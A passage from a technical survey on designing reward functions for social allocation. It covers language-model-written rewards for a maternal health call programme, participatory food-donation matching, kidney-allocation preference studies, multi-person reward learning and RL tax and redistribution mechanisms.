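Behari and colleagues' Decision-Language Model (DLM) lets a health expert state a priority in a sentence. The program passes the sentence to a language model, Google's Gemini Pro, along with a list of the facts recorded about each woman, such as her age, language, schooling and income, and who owns the phone. The language model writes candidate reward functions, each a single line of Python. The program trains a policy on each candidate, simulates it, and calculates each group's share of the total engagement. The language model then uses these figures to pick the candidate that best fits the sentence, and that candidate serves as an example when it writes the next batch. The researchers ran two rounds with two candidates in each.

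The researchers tested DLM on 16 requests, in simulations of 48 women at a time. The data came from a study in which ARMMAN followed 7,668 women for seven weeks and gave 20% of them at least one live call or similar contact. For each request, the researchers wrote their own reward function and treated it as correct. A score of 0 means a policy does no better than calling women at random, and 1 means it does as well as a policy trained on the researchers' function. The default reward scored 0.57 on average, DLM without feedback from simulations 0.87, and the full version 0.93. The full version scored at least 0.9 on 11 of the 16 requests. Its lowest score was 0.74, on the request about women with little education.

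The right answers are themselves debatable. One request was to prioritise everyone but "slightly focus on the oldest". The researchers' reward function for this is

$$R = 0.1\,s + 2\,s \times \text{oldest}$$

where $s$ is 1 if the woman is engaged and "oldest" is 1 if she is in the oldest age group. An engaged week is worth 2.1 points for a woman in that group and 0.1 for anyone else. Few health workers would call a weight 21 times as large a slight focus, yet the same two numbers appear in all 16 right answers. In one run, DLM wrote $s + 0.2\,s \times \text{oldest}$ instead, which gives the oldest women 20% more weight and seems closer to the request.

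A high score also doesn't guarantee that the formula favours the right people. When asked to favour women who don't own their phone, DLM scored 0.97, but on average only 11% of the features in its formulas were in the right answer, and the formulas included only 17% of the features they should have. Behari and colleagues suggest that DLM may use other features that are correlated with the intended ones. They recommend that health experts monitor the simulated results for each group and intervene when a request is ambiguous.

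In *Lightweight Robust Direct Preference Optimization*, Kim, Verma and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned a language model to write these reward functions, using another language model to judge the candidates because human judgements were costly. Asked to prefer "both young and elderly beneficiaries", the model trained by the standard method also favoured people with little schooling or low incomes. Its formula gave 3 bonus points for being in any of three age groups, 2 for any of the three lowest levels of schooling and 1 for any of the three lowest income levels. A poor woman of 35 with little schooling would get the same 3 points as a well-off teenager with a degree. The model trained by Kim and colleagues' own method, which discourages confident answers where the judge is unsure, dropped the bonus for low income but kept the one for little schooling.

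As printed, neither formula would change who gets a call, because a woman earns the bonus whether or not she listens, so it adds nothing to the value of calling her. The 0.3 points that Jain and colleagues gave low-risk women have the same effect. The paper may have abbreviated the code, but a manager who checked only that the formula mentioned the right groups would miss a mistake like this.

### Several priorities at once

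Many requests name more than one group. Verma, Boehmer and colleagues (2024), in *Balancing Act*, give an example with features that can each be 0 or 1. The request is to prioritise women with $A = 0$ and women with $B = 1$, and there are two obvious ways to write it:

$$R' = s\,(1-A)\,B \qquad\qquad R'' = s\,(1-A) + s\,B$$

| Woman | Engaged week under $R'$ | Engaged week under $R''$ |
|---|---|---|
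| $A=0$, $B=1$ | 1 | 2 |
| $A=0$, $B=0$ | 0 | 1 |
| $A=1$, $B=1$ | 0 | 1 |
| $A=1$, $B=0$ | 0 | 0 |

If $A = 0$ means a low income and $B = 1$ means an older woman, $R'$ rewards listening only by older women with low incomes. $R''$ rewards listening by women in either group and counts those in both twice. Neither gives any reason to call a younger woman with a higher income. Both formulas fit the sentence, but a younger woman with a low income has an index of zero under $R'$ and may well get a call under $R''$.

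Since calls are limited, favouring one group usually means helping another less. A reward function is on the Pareto front if no other candidate is at least as good for every named group and better for at least one. Among functions on the front, a gain for one group means a loss for another, so someone has to choose which group to favour. Verma and colleagues found that DLM picked functions from very different parts of the front, sometimes clearly favouring one group. It also picked functions off the front, where another candidate would have helped at least one group without hurting the others. When they asked it to prioritise older women and women with low incomes, it chose a function that strongly benefited one group and left the other worse off than under the default reward.

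Their Social Choice Language Model (SCLM) takes the final choice away from the language model. Gemini Pro still writes the candidates, 20 in all. A separate program then scores every candidate for each stated priority, usually by simulating the policy and measuring how much that group gains or loses compared with the default. A social welfare function chosen by the user combines the scores and selects the winner. The options belong to a family called the generalised mean. For a candidate $R$ with positive scores $s_1, \dots, s_l$ on $l$ priorities, and any $p \le 1$ other than 0,

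$$f_p(R) = \left(\frac{1}{l}\sum_{i=1}^{l} s_i(R)^p\right)^{1/p}$$

Setting $p = 1$ gives the ordinary average, which ranks candidates in the same order as the sum. As $p$ approaches 0, the formula approaches the $l$-th root of the product, and as $p$ goes to minus infinity it approaches the minimum. Lower values of $p$ give more weight to the group that does worst.

In an invented example, candidate X raises the first group's engagement by 40% and lowers the second group's by 5%, so its scores relative to the default are 1.40 and 0.95. Candidate Y raises the first group's engagement by 15% and the second group's by 10%, so its scores are 1.15 and 1.10.

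| $p$ | X | Y | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (sum) | 1.175 | 1.125 | X |
| 0 (product) | 1.153 | 1.125 | X |
| −1 | 1.132 | 1.124 | X |
| −2 | 1.112 | 1.124 | Y |
| −∞ (minimum) | 0.950 | 1.100 | Y |

The sum and the product both select a reward function that harms a group the user asked to prioritise. A user who finds that unacceptable needs the minimum or a fairly low $p$. The scores have to be ratios because percentage changes can be negative, and two negatives multiply to a positive. Losses of 10% for both groups would score +0.01, higher than the −0.002 for a 20% gain in one group and a 1% loss in the other.

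Verma and colleagues tested SCLM on 12 requests that each named two groups. The simulations covered 2,100 women over 12 weeks with 210 calls a week, about three times as many calls per woman as in the Mumbai group. The women's features and their listening without calls came from ARMMAN's records. The effects of calls were synthetic, because real calls were too rare to estimate them well. The results are average changes in the two groups' engagement compared with the default reward:

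| Method | Sum of the two changes | Change for the group that did worse |
|---|---|---|
| One request to the language model | −0.9% | −7.3% |
| DLM | +6.2% | −5.3% |
| SCLM with the sum | +21.5% | +2.2% |
| SCLM with the product | +20.6% | +2.1% |
| SCLM with the minimum | +11.5% | +2.1% |

DLM typically left one of the two groups the user had asked to prioritise worse off than if the user had made no request. SCLM avoided this on average under all three rules, but only when it scored candidates by simulation. When a language model rated the candidates from 1 to 5, the group that did worse lost 6.5% under the sum rule and 1.6% under the minimum rule.

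Surprisingly, choosing by the minimum did not help the worse-off group more than choosing by the sum. One reason may be that the program scored candidates with reward functions a language model had written for each priority, while the table counts only women in the most extreme bracket, such as the lowest of seven income brackets. If "low" and "high" cover three brackets instead of one, the worse-off group loses less under the minimum (2.0%) than under the sum (4.4%), but the two changes then add up to less than zero under every rule.

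The default reward is already designed to maximise total listening, so any other priority tends to lower the total, and SCLM's choices lowered it by about 5% on average. When the total falls, a small group can still gain, but one that includes most of the women can't. In one simulation in the paper, the three lowest income brackets accounted for about 85% of all engagement, so a promise to prioritise women with low incomes means very little without a definition of "low".

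### Groups nobody mentioned

The number of calls is limited, so giving more to one group leaves fewer for others. When Verma and colleagues asked DLM to prioritise women with low incomes, engagement fell among highly educated women. Income and schooling are correlated, so the program had moved calls away from a group that wasn't mentioned in the request. The user probably wouldn't have known that this had happened.

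SCLM lets the user add a priority for each unmentioned feature to keep the distribution of engagement across its groups close to the default. The program measures the change with the earth mover's distance, which depends on how much engagement moves between brackets and how far. On the data from ARMMAN, adding these priorities reduced the unintended shift from 0.316 to 0.099, and the groups the user had named still gained 15.4%, compared with 13.1% before. Adding the same request to DLM's instructions only reduced the shift from 0.302 to 0.276, and the named groups' gain of 6.8% disappeared.

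This safeguard can protect only groups that appear in the data. ARMMAN doesn't record caste or religion, which is a reasonable way to protect the women's privacy, but it means that nobody can check whether a new priority moves calls away from a particular caste. The safeguard also treats the default distribution of calls as the one to preserve, although that distribution is why Jain and colleagues wanted to replace the default reward.

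### Whose priorities

Verma and colleagues describe their method as an election in which reward functions are the candidates and the priorities in a request are the voters. But a single user writes all the priorities, so the method balances one person's wishes against each other. Someone who asks for priority for women with low incomes and for women with little schooling has, in effect, cast two votes for women in both groups. Users can assign weights to correct for this. The paper suggests extending the method to requests from several people, which would bring it closer to a real vote.

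ARMMAN's staff and public health experts are meant to write these requests. Behari and colleagues checked their 16 requests with ARMMAN to make sure they reflected health experts' goals. Jain and colleagues expect service call managers in different Indian states to want different things, and say the system needs testing with more of them. Staff who talk to the women every week may know a great deal about their needs, and are better placed to set priorities than a researcher or a language model. None of these papers reports asking the mothers who should get the calls, or whether more listening is what they want from the programme.

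The papers describe protections for the women. Each woman consents before joining, gets the same recorded messages whether or not she gets live calls, and can request a live call for free by ringing a number and hanging up. Behari and colleagues also call participatory design and democratic criteria for allocation important, and say they considered them in their work with ARMMAN. Consent and the right to ask for a call limit the harm a bad reward function can do, but they give the women no say in the function itself. The option to request a call may also be least useful to women who have stopped paying attention to the programme or who share a phone with their husband.

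DLM, SCLM and WHIRL have so far run only in simulation, and their designers say they would need further testing before any deployment. In 2025 *Beyond Listenership* still described mothers' listening to the automated calls as the deployed planner's main objective.

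## Asking affected people what they value: food donation, kidneys and a farming game

Outside ARMMAN's programme, researchers have asked affected people or the general public what they value, and have found the answers hard to use. The food donation and kidney studies below concern allocation algorithms, not RL, but the researchers had to turn what people care about into numbers, as a reward designer does.

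### Votes on where surplus food should go

412 Food Rescue, a non-profit in Pittsburgh, collects surplus food from shops and canteens. Volunteers drive it to organisations such as food pantries and shelters. Staff called dispatchers choose who receives each donation, and each handles more than 100 on a busy day. They often chose whichever organisation was convenient, and 20% of the recipient organisations received 70% of the donations.

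In *WeBuildAI* (2019), Lee, Kusbit and colleagues spent a year designing a matching algorithm with 23 participants: three of the charity's staff, eight people from recipient organisations, six volunteers and six donors. The main conflict was between sending food where need is greatest and keeping drives short.

Each participant helped to build a model of their own views. In the first session they compared 40 to 50 pairs of invented recipients, which differed in eight factors such as travel time, poverty rate and the number of weeks since the last donation. A program then looked for the weights that best explained the answers. If $x$ lists a recipient's factors and $\beta_i$ holds person $i$'s weights, the recipient's score is

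$$\mu_i(x) = \beta_i^{\top} x$$

and the program treats inconsistent answers as random noise around this score. In the second session, participants wrote their own rules by assigning points to each factor. Later they saw graphs of both models and examples where the two disagreed, and chose the one that represented them better without knowing which was which. Of the 15 who got this far, ten chose the model learned from their comparisons and five chose their written rules.

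When a donation comes in, each person's model ranks all the recipients, and the program combines the rankings with the Borda rule. With $m$ recipients, the first in each ranking gets $m-1$ points, the second gets $m-2$, and so on down to 0. The program then orders the recipients by total points, and the dispatcher sees the top 12 and makes the final choice.

Participants also decided how much each group's votes should count. On average they gave the staff 46% of the vote, recipient organisations 24%, volunteers 19% and donors 11%. Nearly all ranked the staff highest because the staff know the whole operation. Since only three staff members took part, each had about 15% of the total vote, while each person from a recipient organisation had 3%.

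### What changed, and what participation contributed

Lee and colleagues tested the algorithm on 1,760 past donations from five months of 2018. The Gini index in the table measures inequality, from 0 if every organisation gets the same number of donations to 100 if one organisation gets them all.

| Measure | Dispatchers | Participants' algorithm |
|---|---|---|
| Gini index | 68 | 42 |
| Share of donations going to the bottom half of organisations | about 5% | about 20% |
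| Median poverty rate where the food went | 18.3% | 21.6% |
| Median distance | 6.15 miles | 5.5 miles |

The algorithm spread the food more evenly and sent more of it to poor areas, with slightly shorter drives. It is less clear how much of this came from the participants' views. Choosing recipients at random gave an even lower Gini index of 32, so almost any method that ignored the dispatchers' habits would have spread the food more evenly. The researchers didn't test an algorithm designed by the staff alone, which might have done about as well. The test on past donations also can't show whether volunteers would have accepted the new routes.

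All the participants said that including several groups made them trust the algorithm and the charity more, and eight became more sympathetic to the charity. One volunteer, however, trusted the charity less after seeing how little weight its staff gave to poverty and access to food. The staff had assumed that volunteers cared mainly about short drives, but learned that some volunteers' models gave the recipients' needs equal weight. The interviews covered a small group who had chosen to take part, so they are weak evidence about how other people would react.

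The way the researchers asked also affected the answers. One staff member's written rules favoured poor areas, but when she compared pairs of recipients she thought about day-to-day operations and gave priority to travel time. She decided the comparisons better reflected what mattered in practice. A man who ran a shelter and food pantry kept his written rules because he thought policy should follow principles instead of case-by-case judgements, even though the rules predicted only 76% of his later answers and the model learned from his comparisons predicted 90%.

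Across the 14 participants with complete figures, the learned models predicted 83% of new answers on average and the written rules 78%. This test favours the learned models, because the new answers were comparisons like those the models had learned from. It can't show which method came closer to what people value. Social media companies face a similar question when what users say they want differs from what they click.

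### Asking the same question again

When a kidney becomes available, several patients may be able to use it. In 2020 Freedman and colleagues proposed learning from the public how to weigh patients' characteristics, and using the weights to break ties in a kidney exchange, which matches donors with patients. A standard model for this kind of learning, called Bradley-Terry, assumes that a person's choice between patients $A$ and $B$ depends on the weighted differences between them:

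$$\log \frac{P(\text{choose } A)}{P(\text{choose } B)} = \sum_j \beta_j\,(a_j - b_j)$$

Suppose someone's weights are 0.1 for each year of life gained and 0.8 for each dependent. If $A$ would gain ten more years than $B$ but $B$ has one more dependent, the right-hand side is 1 − 0.8 = 0.2, and the model gives a 55% probability that the person chooses $A$. If $A$ would instead gain 30 more years than $B$, the probability rises to 90%. The model therefore allows for some inconsistency when the choice is close. But researchers who ask each question only once can't tell how inconsistent a person is.

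Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues (2024), in *On The Stability of Moral Preferences*, measured this in two studies, with 30 and 82 people recruited online. Participants completed up to ten sessions over two weeks. In each session they made 60 choices, each between two invented patients. Six of the pairs appeared in every session, and twice per session in the larger study. The researchers shuffled the order of the patients and their features to make the repeats harder to notice.

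One pair from the larger study shows how hard some of these choices were. The first patient would gain 10 years of life, had one elderly dependent, had waited five years, would be able to work 20 hours a week and was underweight. The second would gain 20 years, had no dependents, had waited three years, would be able to work 40 hours and was obese. The answers split 53% to 47%. On average, each person gave their own more frequent answer 86% of the time. Allowing for how much this rate varied between people, two answers from the same person would differ about one time in five.

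When nearly everyone agreed on a pair, people repeated their own answer about 99% of the time. But only 5 of the 52 participants analyzed in the larger study gave the same answer every time to each of the six repeated pairs.

Carelessness doesn't seem to be the main reason people changed their answers. For this pair, they took an average of 13.7 seconds to give their less frequent answer and 9.1 seconds to give their usual one. They also rarely used the button for going back to correct a choice. Answers changed more often when a person's own estimated weights put the two patients close together. Boerstler and colleagues point out that these close choices are also the most informative about a person's weights. Shi and Knox's method for choosing weights has this problem, because its questions tend to get closer to a tie as the range narrows.

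People may also change how they decide from one day to the next. To check, the researchers trained a separate model on each session and compared the models' predictions for every pair of patients. Two models of the same person agreed 80% of the time on average, compared with 73% for models of two different people and 89% for models of an imaginary participant who always followed a fixed rule.

The gap between 80% and 89% may mean that people's way of deciding changes between sessions, as Boerstler and colleagues infer, but a person with fixed weights who wavered on close calls would also score below the perfect rule-follower. The small gap between 80% and 73% is also hard to interpret. Each model of the same person used answers from only one session, so it was probably less accurate than the models of different people, which used answers from all their sessions.

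A person who keeps changing their answer may see no important difference between the patients. *Indecision Modeling* (2020) therefore studies indecision about who should get a kidney, where earlier work had looked only at strict preferences. But Boerstler and colleagues note that the patients themselves are not indifferent. A designer who finds a tie still has to decide how to break it, for instance by lottery. For decisions this serious, Boerstler and colleagues recommend asking the same people the same questions on different days. Their participants were a small US sample with no personal stake, and patients or doctors might be more or less consistent.

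### Reasons that don't fit a weighted sum

Even consistent answers may follow a pattern that the model can't represent. For *Can AI Model the Complexities of Human Moral Decision-Making?* (2025), Keswani, Conitzer and colleagues interviewed 20 members of the US public about who should get a kidney. Ten used thresholds or other rules that a plain weighted sum doesn't capture. Some participants simplified the decision by ignoring certain features, and some awarded points for each favourable feature. Four changed their opinions during the interview, and six were unsure of their judgements, some because they wanted more information about the patients.

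A linear model can mispredict a person's choices when their values involve a threshold. Suppose someone thinks that a patient's first two alcoholic drinks a day shouldn't count against them, but that every drink after that should. A linear model might learn a penalty of one point per daily drink and a bonus of 1.5 points for a dependent. If one patient doesn't drink and has no dependents, and another has two drinks a day and one dependent, the person would choose the second, all else being equal. The model would score the second patient lower, because it subtracts 2 points for drinks that the person doesn't count.

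More flexible models can represent thresholds, but they usually need more answers. Lee and colleagues also tried neural networks and decision trees on the food-donation comparisons, but linear regression predicted people's choices best. With perhaps 100 answers per person, a simple model that is wrong in a few cases can easily do better than a complicated one with too little data.

Keswani and colleagues argue that reaching decisions the way people do can matter even more for an algorithm than making accurate predictions, partly because people expect it to justify moral decisions as a human would. Thirteen of their participants thought AI could be useful for allocating kidneys, but 17 wanted caution and substantial human oversight.

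### Twenty-one definitions of respect

One way to learn such reasons is to ask people for them. *Democratizing Reward Design for Personal and Representative Value-Alignment* (Blair, Larson and Law, 2024) describes a chat system that turns a conversation with one person into a reward model. In the first of two studies, 21 people at a university used it to define "respectful" behaviour in a farming game. The game's 6×6 grid is divided into four orchards, each belonging to a different software agent. Participants judged one agent, which could go anywhere, pick apples and collect rubbish.

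To find varied examples, the system sorts over 1,000 recorded trajectories into clusters of similar behaviour and shows the person a typical one from each cluster. The person writes whether the agent acted respectfully and why. The system then uses GPT-4 Turbo, a language model, to guess the person's reasons, such as whether the agent stays in its own orchard, and to suggest alternatives to consider, such as whether the agent takes other agents' apples. The person can correct the guess, and anyone who has changed their mind can explain the examples again, as seven of the 21 participants did.

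Next, the system looks for trajectories it is unsure about. The language model gives each trajectory one probability for the label "respectful" and another for its opposite. If these are 0.99 and 0.01, the model is confident. If they are 0.52 and 0.48, it is close to guessing, so the system asks the person about that trajectory.

The finished reward model is the language model with the conversation added to its instructions. It gives a trajectory 1 if it classifies the behaviour as respectful and 0 if not. Because it reads the whole trajectory, its score can depend on whether the agent cleared the rubbish before picking apples, which no single moment would show. But the score can't express degrees, so for someone who objects to any theft, taking one apple and taking all of them both score 0.

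The second study was about ethical driving. Its nine participants judged scenarios from the Moral Machine, a set of dilemmas in which a self-driving car can't avoid an accident and must stay on course or swerve. In both studies, participants labelled 50 scenarios after the conversation, and the researchers used 20 of these to test several methods. The networks in the table are small neural networks trained on the other 30.

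| Method | Respect | Ethical driving |
|---|---|---|
| Full conversation | 68% | 65% |
| Language model with the person's first explanations only | 59% | 53% |
| A separate network for each person | 59% | 79% |
| One network trained on everyone's labels | 48% | 77% |

The figures for respect are balanced accuracy, which averages accuracy on respectful and disrespectful cases, so always giving the same answer scores 50%. Conversation worked best for respect, but the networks did much better on driving. In the driving task, the networks received a ready-made list of features for each dilemma, and the participants agreed with one another more. Conversation may therefore be most useful when people disagree and the designer doesn't know which features matter.

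The nine-point difference from the simpler method, which used only participants' first explanations, may come partly from the system influencing people's views rather than understanding them better. Many participants said in interviews that their definition of respect had changed, often because of the examples or the system's suggestions, and they labelled the test scenarios after these changes. Blair and colleagues see the changes as helpful reflection. That may be right, but the accuracy figures don't show whether a person thought of something important or accepted a suggestion.

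Some judgements were also hard to explain. Two of the nine participants in the driving study said they relied on intuition in difficult cases, and one of them said they went by "vibes" in three or four dilemmas.

Definitions of respect varied widely. Participants used 12 different features to judge it. One participant used only one, whether the agent stayed in its own orchard, while three used seven each. Only one pair of participants used exactly the same set. On average, two participants shared 36% of the features that either of them used, compared with 46% in the driving study.

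The network trained on everyone's labels did no better than chance on respect. Blair and colleagues interpret this as a sign of real disagreement rather than random noise, and the differences in features support that interpretation. However, everyone labelled the same 50 trajectories, so pooling the labels added many opinions but no new examples of behaviour.

Blair and colleagues did not train an agent on any of these reward models. Based on earlier research, they expect such an agent to be about as accurate as its reward model. This may be optimistic when the reward model is wrong about a third of the time, because RL reinforces whatever behaviour scores well, including behaviour the reward model scores highly by mistake.

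### From many models to one policy

A separate model for each person still leaves the question of what a shared system should do. *Learning the Value Systems of Societies* is an attempt to reduce the number of models by grouping people with similar priorities. Holgado-Sánchez, Vamplew and colleagues (2026), in *Learning the Value Systems of Societies with Preference-based Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning*, ask each person which of two trajectories better serves each value, and which they prefer overall. The program learns one reward for each value, shared by everyone, and a set of weights for each group. If $\mathbf{R}(s,a)$ lists the rewards for taking action $a$ in situation $s$, and $W_g$ holds the weights of group $g$, that group's reward function is

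$$R_g(s,a) = W_g \cdot \mathbf{R}(s,a)$$

Each group then gets its own policy. More groups can fit individual preferences better, but the groups may then differ too little to matter. The researchers therefore measure how well each group's reward reproduces its members' choices and how much the most similar groups disagree.

The method assumes that people nearly agree on what each value means and differ mainly in how important they think it is. That may hold in some fields, and Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues give medicine as an example, but it would not have held for respect in the farming game. They measure how closely the shared definitions match each person's own, so a designer could notice such disagreement. They tested the method in two synthetic environments, not with a real community.

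Adikari, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *LEMUR*, keep a separate reward model for each person, whom they call a teacher. Their system trains several policies at once, each with a different weighting of the teachers. With $\hat r_j$ for the learned reward of teacher $j$ and $w_j$ for that teacher's weight, each policy maximises the expected discounted sum of

$$w_1 \hat r_1 + w_2 \hat r_2 + \dots + w_m \hat r_m$$

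In one task, one teacher wants a simulated running robot to go fast and another wants it to go slowly and save energy. Agents trained on pooled feedback or on the average of the learned rewards barely improved. The two preferences may have cancelled out. If one teacher's reward rises by a point for each extra metre per second and the other's falls by a point, their average is the same at every speed, so the robot has nothing to learn from.

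LEMUR produces a set of policies from which each person chooses, and Adikari and colleagues say it does not infer a single compromise. They scored it using each teacher's best result from any policy in the set, so different policies could please different teachers. This is reasonable if each person has their own robot, but it doesn't show that people who share a robot would be satisfied. They would still need to agree on the weights.

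This way of scoring also gives LEMUR an advantage over methods that train only one policy. Compared with another method that also trained six policies, LEMUR covered a clearly better range of trade-offs on only one of four tasks. Its reward models matched the teachers' rankings well on the running task, scoring 0.90 on Muslimani and colleagues' coefficient, but only 0.35 on a task where a robot arm had to close a drawer.

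The main experiments used scripted teachers, which were programs that answered according to a known reward. In a small test with people, the researchers themselves were the teachers. Each judged 200 pairs of video clips in under half an hour, compared with 3,900 judgements per teacher in the standard simulation. One of the resulting policies was between the two styles of running. Adikari and colleagues describe the small test as a test of feasibility, and we can learn little from it about how people unfamiliar with the system would answer.

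### Who stays, who gains and who is missing

Asking people properly takes a lot of their time. Participants who completed the food-donation study attended four or five individual sessions and were paid $10 an hour. Eight of the 23 participants dropped out because their schedules or jobs changed. In the larger kidney study, only 29 of 82 people answered all 600 questions. People who finish may have more free time or stronger opinions than those who leave, which can skew the results even if the original group was balanced.

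People with a stake in the outcome may also answer strategically. Suppose five people use the Borda rule to rank a pantry, a shelter and a school. Three put the shelter first and the pantry second, two put the pantry first and the shelter second, and all five put the school last. The shelter wins by 8 points to 7. If the two pantry supporters pretend to like the shelter least, the pantry wins by 7 points to 6.

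Exaggerating would be harder in the food-donation study, because participants' answers had to apply to all future donations. But the recipient organisations served neighbourhoods with poverty rates from 5% to 53%, so a higher weight on poverty would have helped some of them and hurt others. Participants in the kidney studies had no stake in their hypothetical choices, so their answers can't show how often real patients would exaggerate.

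Lee and colleagues didn't give a vote to the people who ate the donated food, because those people generally didn't know how the charity matched donations and because the charity, for privacy reasons, had no contact details for them. Staff at the recipient organisations represented them instead. These staff know their clients, but they also have their own interests, such as how easily they can handle a delivery. Nearly all the participants were white, which the researchers attribute to the make-up of the charity's volunteers and of local non-profit staff. The researchers planned to recruit more people from minorities and to find a way to include clients.

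Some affected people can't be asked what they value. In the first kidney study, a patient's number of dependent children was one of the features, so the children's interests counted only as much as an adult participant chose. Future patients can't take part in today's survey, and a self-driving car's designers can't know which pedestrians it will meet. Someone else has to represent these people, or the designer has to protect them directly, for example by limiting the risk to pedestrians. Either way, the designer makes a judgement that a survey of current users can't replace.

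### Consultation without power

Sloane and colleagues, among other critics, argue that consultation can be for show and give participants no real power. An organisation can invite people to workshops and then build what it had already planned. Lee and colleagues cite a related call in participatory design research for scholars to look more critically at who initiates participation and who benefits from it.

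Parts of their own study are open to this criticism. The charity wanted the algorithm before anyone else was consulted, its staff sent the invitations, and the researchers chose the eight factors from a longer list of those people had mentioned in earlier interviews. The staff received almost half the votes. The charity also gained goodwill, which would help it even if the food went to the same places as before.

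Participants did more than express opinions. Their models ranked the recipients, and the groups discussed and set the weights of their votes. The dispatcher's screen shows how each group ranked a recipient, so staff can see when they disagree with the other groups. This gives participants more influence than a workshop whose results a designer is free to interpret. A useful test for other kinds of consultation, including public input on chat assistants, is whether different answers would have produced a different system.

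Participants still wanted a dispatcher to make the final choice, because a person may know things that are missing from the algorithm's data. One staff member gave the example of an organisation that loves peaches and bakes pies with them. But the final say also lets a dispatcher ignore the vote. If the charity published how often its dispatchers overruled the ranking, and why, participants could see how much their votes counted.

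## Sharing out money: a simulated tax planner and a mechanism trained on votes

The food-donation algorithm used votes to rank recipients, but nobody trained a system on those votes. Two experiments published in 2022 used deep RL to decide how a group should share money, so the reward had to represent the interests of the whole group. In one experiment the designers wrote a formula for social welfare, while in the other the system learned to win votes.

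### A planner rewarded for equality and productivity

In *The AI Economist*, Zheng, Trott and colleagues (2022) trained a tax planner in a simulated economy with four or ten workers. The workers move around a grid, collect wood and stone, trade them and build houses. They earn between 10 and 30 coins per house, depending on their skill. The workers are RL systems too, and their rewards rise with the money they have and fall with the effort they put in.

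A run lasts ten tax years. At the start of each year, the planner sets a tax rate for each of seven income brackets. At the end of the year, all the revenue goes back to the workers in equal shares. The best strategy for a worker changes whenever the taxes do, which makes training unstable. The researchers therefore trained the workers without taxes first, then with largely random ones, before letting the planner set its own rates.

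The planner's reward is the change in social welfare at each step. Without discounting, these changes add up to the welfare at the end of the run. In one version, social welfare is equality multiplied by productivity. If $C_i$ is the number of coins worker $i$ has and $N$ is the number of workers,

$$\text{welfare} = \left(1 - \frac{N}{N-1}\,\text{gini}\right) \times \sum_i C_i, \qquad \text{gini} = \frac{\sum_i \sum_j |C_i - C_j|}{2N \sum_i C_i}$$

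The part in brackets is equality, which is 1 if everyone has the same amount and 0 if one worker has everything. Here is an invented example with three workers:

| Situation | Coins | Total | Equality | Welfare |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No taxes | 10, 20, 60 | 90 | 0.44 | 40 |
| 50% tax, everyone works as before | 20, 25, 45 | 90 | 0.72 | 65 |
| 50% tax, top earner earns half as much | 15, 20, 25 | 60 | 0.83 | 50 |

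In the first row, the gaps between the workers are 10, 40 and 50. The double sum counts each gap twice and comes to 200, so the Gini index is 200/(2 × 3 × 90) ≈ 0.37. Equality is 1 − 1.5 × 0.37 ≈ 0.44, and multiplying by 90 gives 40. In the third row, the tax shrinks the economy by a third, but welfare is higher than without taxes.

The formula favours the poor more than its name suggests. With three workers, the highest amount cancels out, and welfare equals twice the lowest amount plus the middle one. If the richest worker in the first row had 160 coins instead of 60, welfare would still be 40. With four workers, the weights from poorest to richest are 2, 4/3, 2/3 and 0. The planner therefore gains from the richest worker's coins only through the tax that goes to the others. It gains nothing from giving anyone more rest, because effort isn't in the formula.

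In the other version, welfare is a weighted average of the workers' utilities, which do include effort. The weights are inversely proportional to the workers' money, so workers with 10, 20 and 60 coins would get weights of 60%, 30% and 10%. Zheng and colleagues chose both formulas, and they present it as an advantage of their method that it can use any objective.

### Better than the textbook formula, at least in simulation

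They compared the planner with no taxes, with a version of the 2018 US federal rates, and with a formula by the economist Emmanuel Saez. The formula calculates the best tax rates from the distribution of incomes and how strongly incomes respond to taxes (their elasticity). In a simple economy where each worker makes one decision, the Saez rates are optimal in theory, and the planner learned nearly the same rates.

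In the economy with trading and building, the planner outperformed the Saez formula by 12% on equality times productivity and 8% on weighted utility with four workers, and by 8.6% and 2% with ten workers. The test was fair to the formula because the researchers gave it the elasticity that worked best in the simulation (about 3) instead of a standard estimate (about 0.87).

In the simulation, one worker's response to a tax can change other workers' incomes, which the Saez formula assumes doesn't happen. When the tax on incomes between 204 and 510 coins rises, the most skilled worker buys less wood and stone, so the two least skilled workers earn less, although their incomes are below that bracket. The workers also learned to pay less tax by alternating between years of high and low income, but the planner still did well.

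The choice of welfare formula also affected which of the older tax systems looked better. The Saez rates always scored higher than the US rates on weighted utility, but the US rates often scored higher on equality times productivity, especially with ten workers. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) cautions that the ranking also depends on people responding to taxes only in the ways the simulation allows. The simulated workers can't hide income from the planner, for example.

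The planner's taxes would be hard to justify to voters. *Deep mechanism design* (Tacchetti, Koster and colleagues, 2025), a review by researchers from both experiments, describes rates above 50% at every income level and up to 80% on lower incomes. High rates on low incomes don't necessarily make poor workers worse off, because everyone gets an equal share of the revenue. But a government would have to explain this, and Zheng and colleagues concede that the planner's taxes may be harder to explain than simpler ones.

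Their only tests with people are in a preprint of the same name (Zheng, Trott and colleagues, 2020), for which they recruited US participants online to play the game for money in groups of four. They removed trading because none of the interfaces they tried was usable enough, and replaced the planner with one fixed set of tax rates it had learned.

In 51 games, these rates did about as well as the Saez and US rates on equality times productivity, and only their advantage over having no taxes was statistically significant. In 60 further games, they beat all three alternatives on weighted utility. People also behaved differently from the simulated workers. Some blocked others from reaching resources or trapped them in corners.

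These tests are encouraging for the weighted-utility formula, but the planner's clear lead over Saez on equality times productivity in simulation did not appear with human participants. The reported results show how participants fared under each tax, but not which tax they preferred. Zheng and colleagues say they don't endorse the rates for a real economy.

### A rule trained to win votes

In *Human-centred mechanism design with Democratic AI* (2022), Koster, Balaguer and colleagues wanted to avoid choosing a welfare formula themselves. They used an investment game for four players. In each round, one player gets 10 coins and the other three each get the same amount, between 2 and 10. Each player decides how many coins to put into a common fund and keeps the rest. The fund grows by 60%, and a rule then divides it among the players.

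The researchers started with three rules from political philosophy. Strict egalitarianism pays everyone the same. The libertarian rule pays in proportion to the coins each player put in, and the liberal egalitarian rule pays in proportion to the share of their own coins that they put in. In this invented round, the players contribute 11 coins, which grow to 17.6:

| Player | Coins received | Coins put in | Strict egalitarian | Libertarian | Liberal egalitarian |
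|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 5 | 4.4 | 8.0 | 4.4 |
| B | 4 | 4 | 4.4 | 6.4 | 8.8 |
| C | 4 | 2 | 4.4 | 3.2 | 4.4 |
| D | 4 | 0 | 4.4 | 0 | 0 |

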